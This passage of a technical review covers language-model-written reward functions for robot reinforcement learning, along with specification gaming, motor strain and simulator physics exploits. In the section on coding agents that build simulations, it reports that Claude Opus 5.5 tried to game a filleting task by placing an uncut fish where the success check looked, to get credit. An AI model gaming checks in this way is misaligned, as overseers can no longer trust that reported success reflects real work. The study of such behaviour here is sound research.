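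The interface problem carries over to robots. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, with a small OpenAI model writing the rewards. On one task, the model had to reward an arm for opening a "cabinet door", but the measured joint belonged to a drawer. The resulting policies had the drawer open in 7% of steps on average, against 36% for the simulator's default reward. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute this to a mismatch between the stated objective and the source code given to the model. They also found that the fitness function for two walking robots uses a variable that is missing from the observation code shown to the model.

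### Robot arms that hold on, hover or stop short

The clearest manipulation case comes from Text2Reward. A robot had to put cube A on cube B and let go. GPT-4's first reward, simplified, was:

```python
if on_target and is_still and not is_grasped:
    return 5
reward = 1 - tanh(5 * gripper_to_cube)
if is_grasped:
    reward += 1
    reward += 1 - tanh(5 * cube_to_target)
return reward
```

The trained robot picked up the cube, stacked it and kept holding it. The robot earns the point for grasping at every step, so holding the stacked cube earns it up to 3 points per step. When the gripper opens, the reward falls to at most 1 until the cube counts as still.

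Holding on to the cube exploits the reward only if success ends the episode. In that case, at a discount factor of 0.95, earning 3 per step forever by holding the cube is worth 60, while success earns 5 once. If the episode continues after success, a released cube earns 5 per step, so letting go is the best policy. A robot that keeps holding is then stuck in a local optimum, because the reward falls before it rises. GPT-4's values seem to have been chosen for episodes that continue, but the reward function alone doesn't show which case applies.

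After a person commented that the robot should release the cube, GPT-4 wrote a reward that gives 10 for a released cube and at most 5 for a held one. It also added 3 points for letting go, but no robot can collect them because they are in a block that runs only while the gripper is holding the cube. The mistake did no harm here because the higher reward for a released cube already made releasing it worthwhile.

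Another reward that GPT-4 wrote in Text2Reward, for pulling open a drawer, has no term for gripping the handle. It gives 2 points per step when the hand is within 10 centimetres of the handle and 8 points once the drawer is fully open. In between, the drawer's position adds only 0.1 per metre, so pulling it out by 30 centimetres raises the reward by 0.03. The best policy still opens the drawer, provided that the episode continues afterwards, but a policy that has learned to collect the 2 points gets almost no further reward until the drawer is fully open. The expert's reward for the same drawer has terms for the grasp and for pulling speed.

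Loose thresholds cause a milder problem. When the task is to push a swivel chair to a target, the expert reward gives credit for arrival once the chair is within 0.15 metres. GPT-4's version, written with an example reward to copy from, gives it within 0.3 metres, so a chair left 0.25 metres from the target counts as having arrived. The reward also has a penalty that grows with distance, which gives the robot some incentive to push the chair closer, and Xie and colleagues report that robots trained with such rewards solved the task reliably.

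Restricting what the model may write can rule out some of these faults. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, let GPT-4 choose only the targets and weights in a fixed set of terms:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\!\left(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\right).$$

Here $r_i$ is the gap between some quantity and its target $\psi_i$, and $n_i$ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero. The robot therefore gains nothing by overshooting the target, and there is no bonus it can collect repeatedly. A planner, rather than a trained policy, chooses the robot's movements by simulating a short way ahead. This design is less flexible because the rewards can't change during a task.

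Fixed reward terms don't prevent omissions. When asked to write a reward for opening a drawer, GPT-4 often rewarded the drawer being open but left out a term for bringing the hand to the handle. Yu and colleagues reduced such failures by having a first model fill in a description of the movement, starting with where the palm should go. The tests for success were also looser than the instructions. If the instruction was to move one object to another, getting within 10 centimetres counted as success, and a lift "to 0.5 m" counted from 0.4 m.

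### What a reader can catch before training

Running the code is enough to reveal some faults. Xie and colleagues checked 200 rewards written by GPT-4, half of them with an example to copy from, and found that 10 to 13% failed to run, mostly because the code misused the simulator's attributes or invented new ones. Feeding the error messages back brought the rate close to zero. But this count treats any reward that runs as correct, which would include the reward for carrying a key.

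Simple arithmetic can reveal much of the rest. For every term that a robot can collect repeatedly, $w/(1-\gamma)$ gives the term's value if the robot never moves on, which can be compared with the bonus for finishing. It also takes little effort to run the reward function on a few hand-made situations, such as an arm doing nothing, an arm hovering and a finished task, and see which scores highest. Either check would expose the problem with the hovering arm. Reading the code line by line should also reveal the 3 points that no robot can collect.

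A term in reward code can look exploitable even when another term prevents the exploit. GPT-4's reward for lifting a cube adds 0.1 for each metre above the target height, with no upper limit, but it also subtracts 0.4 for each metre of distance from that height. Lifting the cube past the target therefore always lowers the reward. A search for unlimited terms would wrongly flag this code.

The reward for opening a cabinet door is more awkward. In condensed form, two of its lines are:

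```python
goal_reward = 0.4 * (door_angle - target_angle)    # no upper limit
static_reward = 1.0 if handle_is_still else 0.0    # also paid while shut
```

Xie and colleagues show a robot opening a door after training on a reward that GPT-4 wrote without an example, even though the reward seems to favor doing nothing. A robot that never touches the door gets 1.0 per step. At a discount of 0.95, opening the door by one radian is worth at most 8 over the rest of the episode, and about ten steps of movement would forfeit that much. A likely explanation is that the simulator's test for stillness tolerates slow movement, as the expert reward's own test does, so a door that swings open gently can still count as still. That test is in a function the reward calls, outside the code a reader would normally check.

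Xie and colleagues report a reward for a back flip by a one-legged hopper whose main term is the speed of the foot joint in either direction. A comment in the code justifies this term with "which means a flip is happening". No term measures whether the body turns over, so the hopper could earn the reward by twitching its foot. But when Xie and colleagues watched 100 attempts, they counted a back flip in every one. Perhaps flipping was the easiest way for this body to collect the reward, but nobody could have predicted that from the code alone.

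Reading the reward code can show that an exploit would earn reward, but not whether training will find it or whether the robot can physically carry it out. It is also easy to miss terms that nobody wrote, such as a limit on motor torque. When a policy behaves oddly, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate checks for faults that look alike. If the behaviour seems physically impossible and a scripted policy can reproduce it, that suggests a fault in the simulator. If the learner's estimates go wrong near the end of episodes, the code that marks those endings may be at fault. For the arm with the closeness bonus, an error in that code could change how much reward the arm appears to lose by finishing, even if every line of the reward was right.

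## Gaits and motions that would damage a real robot

Reward code with no arithmetic mistakes can still train a gait that would wreck a real robot. A simulated motor delivers whatever torque (turning force) the policy commands, up to a limit, and usually never warms up. The simulated robot's gears don't wear and its feet don't crack. Unless a term in the reward penalizes motions that would cause overheating, wear or cracks, training doesn't discourage them. It often favors them, since full power is usually the quickest way to accelerate.

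*The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, reports early policies that earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the feet. They had learned bang-bang control, in which a motor command flips between its two extremes. Rewards can also fail to penalize excessive force. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a high-scoring simulated care robot pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons.

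Selecting rewards by fitness adds to the problem. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which extends Eureka to real robots, points out that over-exerting the motors can often raise the score in simulation. A loop that ranks rewards by speed will drop a reward whose torque penalty slows the robot down.

### The usual terms and what they prevent

Engineers who train policies for real robots add terms for the loads and motions they want to avoid.

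| Term | What it charges for | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | The square of each motor's torque | Overheated motors, strained gears |
| Action change | The difference between successive commands | Jitter |
| Joint limits | Movement past a joint's safe range | Joints hitting their end stops |
| Body height | Distance from normal standing height | Crawling, dragging the belly |
| Body tilt | Departure from level | Running nose-down or on one hip |
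| Foot slip | Foot speed while the foot touches the ground | Dragging the feet |
| Foot impact | Landing force | Hard landings |

One penalty term can't replace another. A robot that holds a deep crouch strains its knee motors the whole time, but its commands hardly change, so only the torque term penalizes the crouch. Jitter can keep average torque modest while the commands change at every step.

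Ma and colleagues print a human-written reward for the Go1 that has 12 terms and gives at most 0.02 per step for matching the target speed. If all 12 motors exert 10 newton-metres, the torque term subtracts 0.0024, or 12% of that maximum. A body 10 centimetres too low subtracts 0.006, or 30%. Someone has to guess these weights, which determine how much wear is acceptable for a given gain in speed.

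Other penalties apply only above a threshold. A humanoid reward in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises the square of any landing force above 1,100 newtons.

Heat is harder to cover because it builds up, so a torque that is harmless in a cold motor can be dangerous in a hot one. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) therefore feeds motor temperatures to the policy. Its reward penalises heating that exceeds an allowance, which shrinks as the motor nears its maximum temperature. But its training episodes last only 20 seconds, probably too short for a cold motor to overheat. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) avoids this problem by starting its simulated motors at temperatures from 25°C below the maximum to 10°C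 above it, and loading the robot with up to 5 extra kilograms.

A reward with more terms isn't necessarily safer. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but policies trained with far fewer terms and with random pushes worked on real humanoids.

### DrEureka and the Go1 that fell over

The 0.0 metres per second that Eureka's reward produced on a real Go1 was a fall. The task was to run forward at 2 metres per second, and GPT-4's final reward was

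$$r = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,|a_t - a_{t-1}| - 0.25\,\|\omega\|,$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $a_t$ the current command and $\omega$ the body's rotation speed. GPT-4 had included a smoothness term without being asked. But the reward has no term for height or tilt, and a body that slides along at a steady angle isn't rotating, so the last term costs it nothing.

In simulation, the robot reached 1.83 metres per second with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. On the real floor, it fell on its face at the starting line. Anyone watching the simulation would have rejected this gait, so this is a case of specification gaming rather than a sound gait that failed in the real world.

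Ma and colleagues changed the prompt to tell GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with "minimal action rate". They also specified that the torso should stay level and near a height of 0.34 metres, and that the legs should move smoothly and keep away from their joint limits. They otherwise kept Eureka's reward search. In a later stage, GPT-4 also set the ranges for domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics.

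| Reward | Domain randomization | Simulated speed (m/s) | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 1.83 | 0.0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | – | 1.35 |
| Human-written | Human-designed | – | 1.32 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's, average of 16 | – | 1.66 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's, best of 16 | – | 1.83 |

(The two figures of 1.83 are a coincidence. One is the simulated speed of the policy that fell over, the other the real speed of the best one.)

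The first two rows isolate the effect of the safety instruction on the reward, because neither policy was trained with domain randomization. The policy trained with the instruction was 0.13 metres per second slower in simulation, but it walked on the real robot, whereas the policy trained without it fell. Still, each row comes from only one final reward, and a model can write very different rewards from the same prompt.

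The third and fourth rows both use the human-designed randomization, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of using a machine-written reward instead of a human-written one. The speeds are almost equal, at 1.35 and 1.32, and the spread for the human design is 0.44, so neither reward is clearly faster. The human reward also came with a curriculum, which gradually raises the target speed during training, so the reward isn't the only difference between the two rows.

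The comparison of 1.83 with 1.32 does not show the effect of the reward alone, because the randomization changed too. It also compares the best of 16 configurations, chosen by their results on the real robot, with a single human one.

If the first two rewards had been candidates in the same search, the loop would have kept the one whose robot fell over. Fitness for this task was $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$, summed over the episode, so a steady 1.83 metres per second scores 0.89 per step and a steady 1.70 scores 0.70. DrEureka avoided this outcome by including the safety instruction in the prompt for every candidate, but fitness was still highest for the candidates that gave up the least speed.

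GPT-4's final reward has five factors, for speed, height, tilt, joint limits and smoothness, and all five are requirements in the prompt. It has no factor for torque or foot impact, which are not in the prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can turn a person's list of physical requirements into working code, but much weaker evidence that it would choose the right requirements without that list.

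### Multiplying terms and adding them

DrEureka's reward for the Go1 multiplies its terms:

$$r = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5\|g-g^*\|}\; L\; e^{-0.1\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|}.$$

Here $h$ is the torso's height, $g$ is the direction of gravity as the robot senses it, and $g^*$ is that direction when the body is level. $L$ is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. Each factor is at most 1, so a low value for any one of them shrinks the whole reward.

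The table compares this product with a plain average of the same five factors for some invented behaviours, all with the torso level and at the right height.

| Behaviour | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth run at 1.8 m/s (action change 1) | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Jerky run at 2.0 m/s (action change 10) | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| The same jerky run, with a joint past its limit | 0 | 0.67 |
| Standing still | 0.14 | 0.83 |

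Multiplying the factors gives the jerky run half the reward of the smooth one, while averaging them lowers its reward by only 0.07, because it still gets full marks on the other four factors. Averaging also rewards standing still nearly as much as running, since a motionless robot is level, smooth and within its limits. An engineer could fix this by giving speed a larger weight, but then jerkiness would matter even less.

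Multiplying the reward's factors gives the learner very little guidance on how to improve when the robot is lying on its side. The tilt factor is then below 0.001, so the reward is close to zero whatever else the robot does.

The obvious fix for a jerky gait is to add a penalty afterwards, but Ma and colleagues warn that the robot can become overly conservative if the penalty outweighs the other terms. Eureka's reward shows how this happens. In a simplified case without the rotation term, the commands have to change by one unit for every metre per second of speed. With the weight of 0.25 that GPT-4 chose, the best speed is then about 1.7 metres per second, which earns 0.53 per step, while standing still earns 0.14.

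If the weight is raised to 0.6, the best running speed drops to about 1.1 metres per second. Running at that speed earns roughly 0.01, so standing still is the better policy. The best behaviour jumps from running at 1.4 metres per second to standing still at a weight of about 0.5. The product can fail in the same way, but under the same assumption its smoothness constant would have to exceed 1, ten times the value GPT-4 chose.

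Something similar may explain why the human-written reward needs its curriculum. Ma and colleagues found that training with the reward made little progress in simulation without it. The reward's speed term at a standstill is $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth of its maximum, so a robot starting to speed up towards 2 metres per second incurs the penalties and gains almost no reward. GPT-4's speed factor is 0.14 at a standstill and rises as the robot speeds up.

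### Over-exerted motors under the same reward

The Go1 reward has no torque term, so it does not penalize overworking the motors as long as the commands change smoothly. Whether the motors were overworked depended on the domain randomization.

DrEureka normally gives GPT-4 the range of each physical parameter within which the first policy still works. Ma and colleagues withheld these ranges in one experiment and gave much wider ones in another, while keeping the same reward that had produced a stable run. In both cases, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way on the real robot, and many set off the controller's motor protection, which cuts the power.

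The torque histograms in the appendix compare hip torques recorded on the real robot under different randomization settings. The DrEureka policies exert less torque than policies trained on the full width of the working ranges. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to very wide ranges, especially for friction, which make the robot use more force. Both sets of policies used the reward written under the safety instruction, so the histograms don't show whether that instruction reduces torque.

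The prompt for a harder task, balancing on a yoga ball, included an instruction to penalise "jittery or fast actions that may burn out the motors" and a suggested scale for a torque term. The final reward penalises large commands and changes in command, but again has no torque term. During the search, GPT-4 raised the smoothness weight from 0.1 to 0.5. The average change in command, calculated by dividing the logged totals by episode length, fell by more than a third, while the average task score rose from 116 to 408.

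So the loop doesn't always work against safety terms. Fitness here was time on the ball, and jittering probably doesn't help a robot balance. The robot stayed on the real ball in the laboratory for 15.4 seconds on average.

### Penalties and hard constraints

A penalty sets a price on strain, and a policy will pay it if the extra speed is worth more. A constraint sets a limit instead. In its usual form, the policy maximises the expected reward $J_R$ while keeping an expected cost $J_C$, such as total torque above a safe level, under a bound $d$:

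$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A common solution is to train on $J_R - \lambda (J_C - d)$ and adjust the weight $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit $d$ and lowering it while the policy is below the limit. The engineer sets the limit in physical units, which may come from a motor's data sheet, and doesn't have to guess how to weigh torque against speed.

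This removes the need to guess weights, but the designer must still choose the right quantity to limit. A limit on torque allows any amount of foot impact. A limit on an expected total can also allow a single violent spike, which may be enough to strip a gear. If no gait can meet the limit, $\lambda$ keeps growing until the robot barely moves, as it would under an oversized penalty.

Many rewards fall between the two. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025), one term has a weight of −5 and applies only when torque leaves its permitted range. The joint-limit factor in DrEureka's reward takes away at most 1 point, even though it cancels the entire reward for a step in which a joint exceeds its limit. A policy could still overextend a joint for one step if that led to more reward later.

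Engineers can also build the limit into the simulator, so that the policy can't exceed it to earn more reward. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) trained a trotting policy with a motor model that caps the torque available at each speed and delays each command. A policy trained this way can't learn to depend on torque that the real motor doesn't have, though it can still run the motor at its limit indefinitely.

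*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 to propose rules, written in a formal logic, about how signals may change over time. The method sets the rules' numerical thresholds from recordings of expert motion instead of leaving them to the language model, and it discards rules that the expert regularly breaks. The reward then measures how far the robot is from breaking the remaining rules. The results so far come only from simulation.

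A loop like Eureka's could also apply a constraint at selection, by first rejecting every policy that exceeds the torque limit and then ranking the rest by fitness. A reward that slows the robot to protect its motors would then no longer rank below one whose policy exceeds the limit. A held-out check would have to measure something other than torque, such as impact.

### Other machine-written rewards on hardware

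In its second real-robot test, DrEureka trained a LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints, to turn a cube. The human-written reward penalises torque and the work the motors do. GPT-4's reward penalises neither, and it has no term penalising changes between successive actions, even though the prompt asked for smooth motion.

The best DrEureka policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the human design. The average DrEureka policy turned it 4.67 radians and held it for 16.3 seconds, while the human design held it for the full 20. Ma and colleagues don't report the load on the hand's motors, so we can't tell whether leaving out the torque term increased it.

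In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison on an Allegro hand with touch sensors in its fingertips, keeping the transfer procedure of an earlier human-designed system and replacing only the reward. Policies trained on rewards from three language models averaged 1.18 to 1.37 full rotations per attempt and kept going for 20.7 to 25.1 seconds. Those trained on the human-written reward averaged 0.99 rotations and 20.0 seconds.

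The human-written reward gave the longest attempts in simulation, but the order reversed on the real hand. Field and colleagues suggest that the faster policies had learned to react to small changes in contact, and that the smoother signals from real touch sensors let them catch a slip early. So a fast motion that looks risky in simulation isn't always worse on hardware.

One of the rewards from their search, written by the model DeepSeek-R1, has no term for torque or action change. It has a term for keeping the object slow, worth at most 0.5, but that term stayed at 0.49 throughout a training run, so it barely penalized speed. The published measures, rotations and holding time, would not show strain on a finger joint.

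Sadikoglu and colleagues come closest to measuring how much stress a gait puts on a robot. They ran a trot trained on a machine-written reward on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They compared it with Unitree's own controller and with a policy trained on a hand-written reward, running seven or eight trials of each. The trot trained on the machine-written reward had gentler foot contacts and lower joint jerk (the rate at which a joint's acceleration changes) than Unitree's controller, and it kept the steadiest rhythm of the three.

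People had built much of that caution into the system. The prompt template for this simulator requires every reward to include terms for body height, orientation, time with the feet in the air, the contact pattern of the gait and the spacing of the feet. Forward commands on the real robot never exceeded 0.6 metres per second. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not measure torque or power, and they warn that their joint-motion figures are not firm evidence about energy use.

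## Errors in the simulated physics

Even a correct reward can train unwanted behaviour if the simulated physics is wrong. Suppose a football task rewards only goals, which is what people want, but the simulated turf can launch the ball into the net without a kick. The policy will learn to score by using the turf this way.

One can distinguish an exploited physics error from a flaw in the objective by comparing the policy's return in the simulator, $J_R(\pi;\hat M)$, with its return in the real world, $J_R(\pi;M)$. A policy that exploits the simulated physics has a high return in the simulator and a low one in the real world. The arm that hovers beside its goal would have a high return in both, because hovering is physically possible and the objective rewards it.

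*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes a less obvious case. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model controlling a simulated humanoid directly, had to kick a ball into a goal. It found that the robot couldn't stay standing, so it designed a kick that hit the ball during the fall, and it scored. A real humanoid could presumably score the same way, so anyone who objects to this solution would need to change the task rather than the simulated physics.

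How far apart can the two returns be? Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, a system that trains humanoid controllers in several simulators at once, give a bound:

$$\left|J_R(\pi;\hat M)-J_R(\pi;M)\right| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the simulator's largest error in a single step, over all states and actions, and $L$ limits how steeply a state's value can change as the state changes. At a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is 99. Because $\Delta$ is a worst case, the bound guarantees little for a simulator that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong about one kind of contact. Training by trial and error tends to find that contact if exploiting it increases the reward.

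### Energy from the time step

Simulators advance in steps of a few milliseconds. The simplest rule for a step, Euler's method, treats speed and force as constant until the next one. For a mass on a spring with angular frequency $\omega$ and a step of length $h$, this multiplies the energy $E$ by a little more than 1 each time:

$$E_{n+1} = (1+h^2\omega^2)\,E_n.$$

With time steps of one millisecond, a mass that swings once a second gains 4% in energy every second, while one that swings ten times a second has 51 times its original energy after one second.

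*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve virtual creatures and programs, describes how Karl Sims tried to evolve swimmers in a simulator that used Euler's method. This worked well for typical motion, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the method's accumulated error drove them through the water. Modern physics engines mostly use integration rules that keep energy steadier, but contact between bodies remains a problem.

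### Bodies that overlap

Two bodies that are apart at one step can overlap at the next, and the engine then has to separate them. MuJoCo, a widely used engine, does this over several steps. PhysX, the engine behind several robot simulators, pushes the bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. The push can add energy that no motor supplied.

In another of the 2018 anecdotes, a simulator of soft creatures saved computation by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. Their undersides then sank into the ground between steps, and the corrective push let them vibrate across it. OpenAI saw similar behavior in 2019 in agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Hiders exploited errors in the contact physics to get ramps out of the arena, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running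 a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

The best recent measurements are of failures that the simulated physics caused. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited robot benchmarks by recording every physics step. In one episode, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while the robot wasn't touching it, and the benchmark recorded a failure. Of one policy's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 contained an ejection like this or a similar artifact.

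The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision code, which mishandles small pieces of thin wall. In the basket task, the engine reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between can and wall, but in the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the pieces reported as overlapping were a median of 15 millimetres apart. The researchers then placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket, without a robot, and counted how often each engine threw it out.

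| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Median exit speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark's settings | 91% | 8.77 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 |
| MuJoCo, faster removal of overlap | 42% | 1.99 |

Giving the solver more iterations, which one would expect to improve accuracy, nearly doubled the exit speed.

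None of this shows a policy learning to use the fault, but a policy rewarded for throwing a can far would score highly by setting it down beside the wall. The fault could already help a policy by accident, since a can that flies out sometimes lands back in the basket, and 16 successful episodes of the basket task contained an artifact. On another benchmark, the audit found objects that stuck to an open gripper, which could let a policy succeed without learning to grasp.

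### Friction and motors

Simulators usually model friction with a simple law that has one or two coefficients per pair of surfaces. If a coefficient is too high, a simulated arm can drag a drawer open by pressing on its handle, even though a real finger would slip. *Real-IKEA* (2026) calls reliance on friction a "friction trap" and sets out to show that accurate contact shapes and calibrated resistance lead a policy to use the handle's geometry instead. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a soft contact model can also let a part slide into place during tight-fitting assembly when the real part would jam.

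Simulators often idealise motors too. A policy trained without a realistic motor model, like the one Sadikoglu and colleagues used, can learn a leap or a recovery step that the hardware can't produce.

According to *ConCent* (2026), training in simulation often exploits unrealistic contacts and produces policies that fail on real robots. To address this, its method fits the shapes of the contact surfaces to one real demonstration, then restricts training to the sequence of contacts seen there. Warnings about this problem are easier to find than counts of how many trained policies depend on a physics error.

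### The speed cap on the cube

When Ma and colleagues used DrEureka to train a robot hand to turn a cube, inaccuracies in the simulation produced extreme readings of the cube's angular velocity. The reward code receives this velocity as a finite difference, the change in orientation divided by the time between readings, and the division magnifies small errors. If a contact jolts the cube by 0.02 radians (about one degree) within a hundredth of a second, the estimate is 2 radians per second.

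People worked around the fault in two places. The fitness function clips the speed to between −0.25 and 0.25 radians per second, and the prompt asks for a speed of about 0.25. The prompt gives safety as the reason. Only a caption for the paper's readers mentions the faulty readings, so GPT-4 had no way to allow for them. (The human-written reward has the same clip, so the engineers who wrote it may have met the problem first.)

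The prompt also says that faster rotation is fine, and GPT-4's reward for angular velocity $\omega$ keeps rising:

$$r(\omega)=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if } \omega \le 0.25\\ 0.25+\left(1-e^{0.25-\omega}\right) & \text{if } \omega > 0.25.\end{cases}$$

The caption says the policy gets no explicit reward for turning faster than 0.25, but under this formula it does.

| Measured speed (rad/s) | Fitness per step | GPT-4's speed reward |
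|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| −10 | −0.25 | −10 |

A false reading of 10 therefore earns five times as much as the requested speed. The damage stops there, because the formula levels off at 1.25. (The code also caps this term at 2.5, a value it can never reach.)

Clipping can also make the score differ from how far the cube turns. If the hand turns the cube forward at 0.25 for nine steps and back at 2.25 in the tenth, the cube ends where it began. The fitness function counts the backward step as only −0.25, so the total is 9 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.0, which is 80% of the score for ten steps of steady turning. GPT-4's reward gives zero for the same motion because it doesn't limit the penalty for turning backwards. Ma and colleagues report no such rocking, and on the real hand their best policy turned the cube at an average of 0.47 radians per second.

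A person had to notice the bad readings. Eureka's loop computes reward and fitness from the same simulator, so without the clip, a false speed could raise both and look like progress in the reward reflection. Rewriting the reward can stop a policy from gaining reward through a fault like this, but the fault stays in the simulator, and a policy trained on the next reward for the same cube may exploit it again.

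### Simulations that coding agents build and attack

Coding agents now write some of the physics as well. Aggarwal and Welleck had instances of Claude Opus 5.5 build 25 simulations of physical work, including wine pouring, welding and fish filleting. One agent builds a simulation and gathers evidence that it behaves properly. In each of three rounds, four other agents audit the simulation and report problems for the builder to fix. One of the auditors tries to break the simulation using only commands that a robot is allowed to send.

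The adversarial audits found a real defect in about three quarters of the simulations. In the football simulation, pushing the ball into the turf launched it at high speed with no contact from the robot. In a simulation of mixing ingredients, lowering a bowl past the edge of the counter left the sauce floating at counter height. A reward for ball speed would increase when the first defect launched the ball, and a check for sauce on the floor could miss the second defect.

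The audits also caught errors during ordinary use. A welding arc joined a bracket that was no longer there, because the heat model had kept a copy of the bracket at its starting position. A tilted pan leaked most of its sauce through its steel wall.

After fixing a defect that the adversarial auditor had found, the builder replayed the auditor's sequence of commands to confirm the fix. This test shows only that the same commands no longer trigger the defect. A ball pushed into the turf at another angle might still fly, and the next auditor might not try that angle. Each round uses new audit agents, but they run on the same model as the builder and may miss the same defects. Aggarwal and Welleck don't report how many defects the last round found. They also didn't train policies in these simulations by reinforcement learning, which would try far more actions than an auditor does.

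Claude Opus 5.5 also tried to game a task in the filleting simulation, this time in a way that better physics would not have prevented. The robot had to cut the fillets off a fish and put the remaining frame in a separate pan. The model put the whole uncut fish in that pan to get partial credit, on the assumption that the success check looked only for the frame. It got no reward because the check also detected fillet meat in the pan.

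### Ways to expose a physics exploit

One test is to run the policy in a second simulator, where a trick that depends on PhysX's collision code should fail. The result can depend heavily on the simulator's settings, however. MuJoCo threw the can in 5% of positions at its default setting and in 42% when set to remove overlap faster. A trick that depends on an assumption both engines share, such as perfectly rigid bodies, will still work in the second simulator.

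Failure in a second simulator does not prove that a policy exploited the first one, because a policy can apparently be fitted too closely to one engine without using any particular bug. Lei and colleagues trained humanoids to imitate 14 motions and tested them in MuJoCo, which they had kept out of training. Training in three other simulators together raised the success rate by 52.8% over training in Isaac Sim alone.

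Rerunning a simulation with a smaller time step exposes errors that shrink with the step. Sims's swimmers would have slowed down, because the energy that Euler's method adds per second is roughly proportional to the time step $h$. Aggarwal and Welleck describe such a check for their whiteboard simulation, which tests whether the ink behaves the same at finer time steps. But the false overlap in PhysX comes from geometry. Removing 21.5 millimetres of overlap in a 4-millisecond step takes 5.4 metres per second, and removing it in 2 milliseconds would take almost 11, so a finer step could increase the reward from that exploit.

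Domain randomization helps when a trick works only at one exact value of friction or mass, but as Lei and colleagues point out, it doesn't change the engine's contact solver, integration rule or motor model. Making a simulated can ten times heavier hardly changed how often PhysX threw it. The simulator in DrEureka's yoga-ball task could model only a rigid ball, and no setting of mass or bounciness makes a rigid ball deform. An error in the physics doesn't always ruin a policy, though. Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 about this limitation when it chose the randomization ranges, and the policy balanced on the real ball.

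Zhou and colleagues use a more precise test, replaying the recorded commands exactly and changing a single solver setting, so any difference in outcome comes from that setting. On the basket task, 18 of one policy's 23 failures became successes once a limit made PhysX separate bodies slowly. The same replay could show whether a suspicious success depends on a violent separation. However, someone must first identify the suspicious success, and the changed setting can itself reduce success. In new runs with the limit on throughout, success at putting various objects in a basket fell from 87.5% to 50% for one policy and from 95% to 45.5% for another, perhaps because the limit also weakens a gripper's hold.

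Their monitor can also flag possible exploits by detecting objects that move faster than gravity or contact with the robot can explain. It adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing to each 4-millisecond step, which is acceptable for an audit but slow for training with thousands of parallel robots. It would miss a slow exploit, such as a drawer that opens because of excessive friction.

A trial on the real robot tests all the simulated physics at once and can reveal errors that every simulator shares. Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether policies that pass in simulation also work on hardware. A failed trial doesn't identify the cause, since the robot can fall because the motor model was wrong or because the policy exploited an error in the simulated contact. A successful trial covers only the situations the robot encountered, so a policy that runs for twenty seconds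 without a disturbance may still rely on unrealistic contact physics when it stumbles.

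## High benchmark scores for unwanted behaviour

Training in a perfect simulator would still produce unwanted behaviour if the fitness measure rewarded it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested how well benchmark scores, which often serve as the fitness measure, match human ratings of recorded behaviour.

### Ratings of 257 recordings

Two of the researchers rated 257 clips from four benchmarks. Meta-World has a robot arm that opens drawers and pushes objects, and Gym MuJoCo has simple bodies that run, swim or balance. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot arm that scratches, feeds or washes a patient. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has 27 tasks for a humanoid, and the study used walking and crawling.

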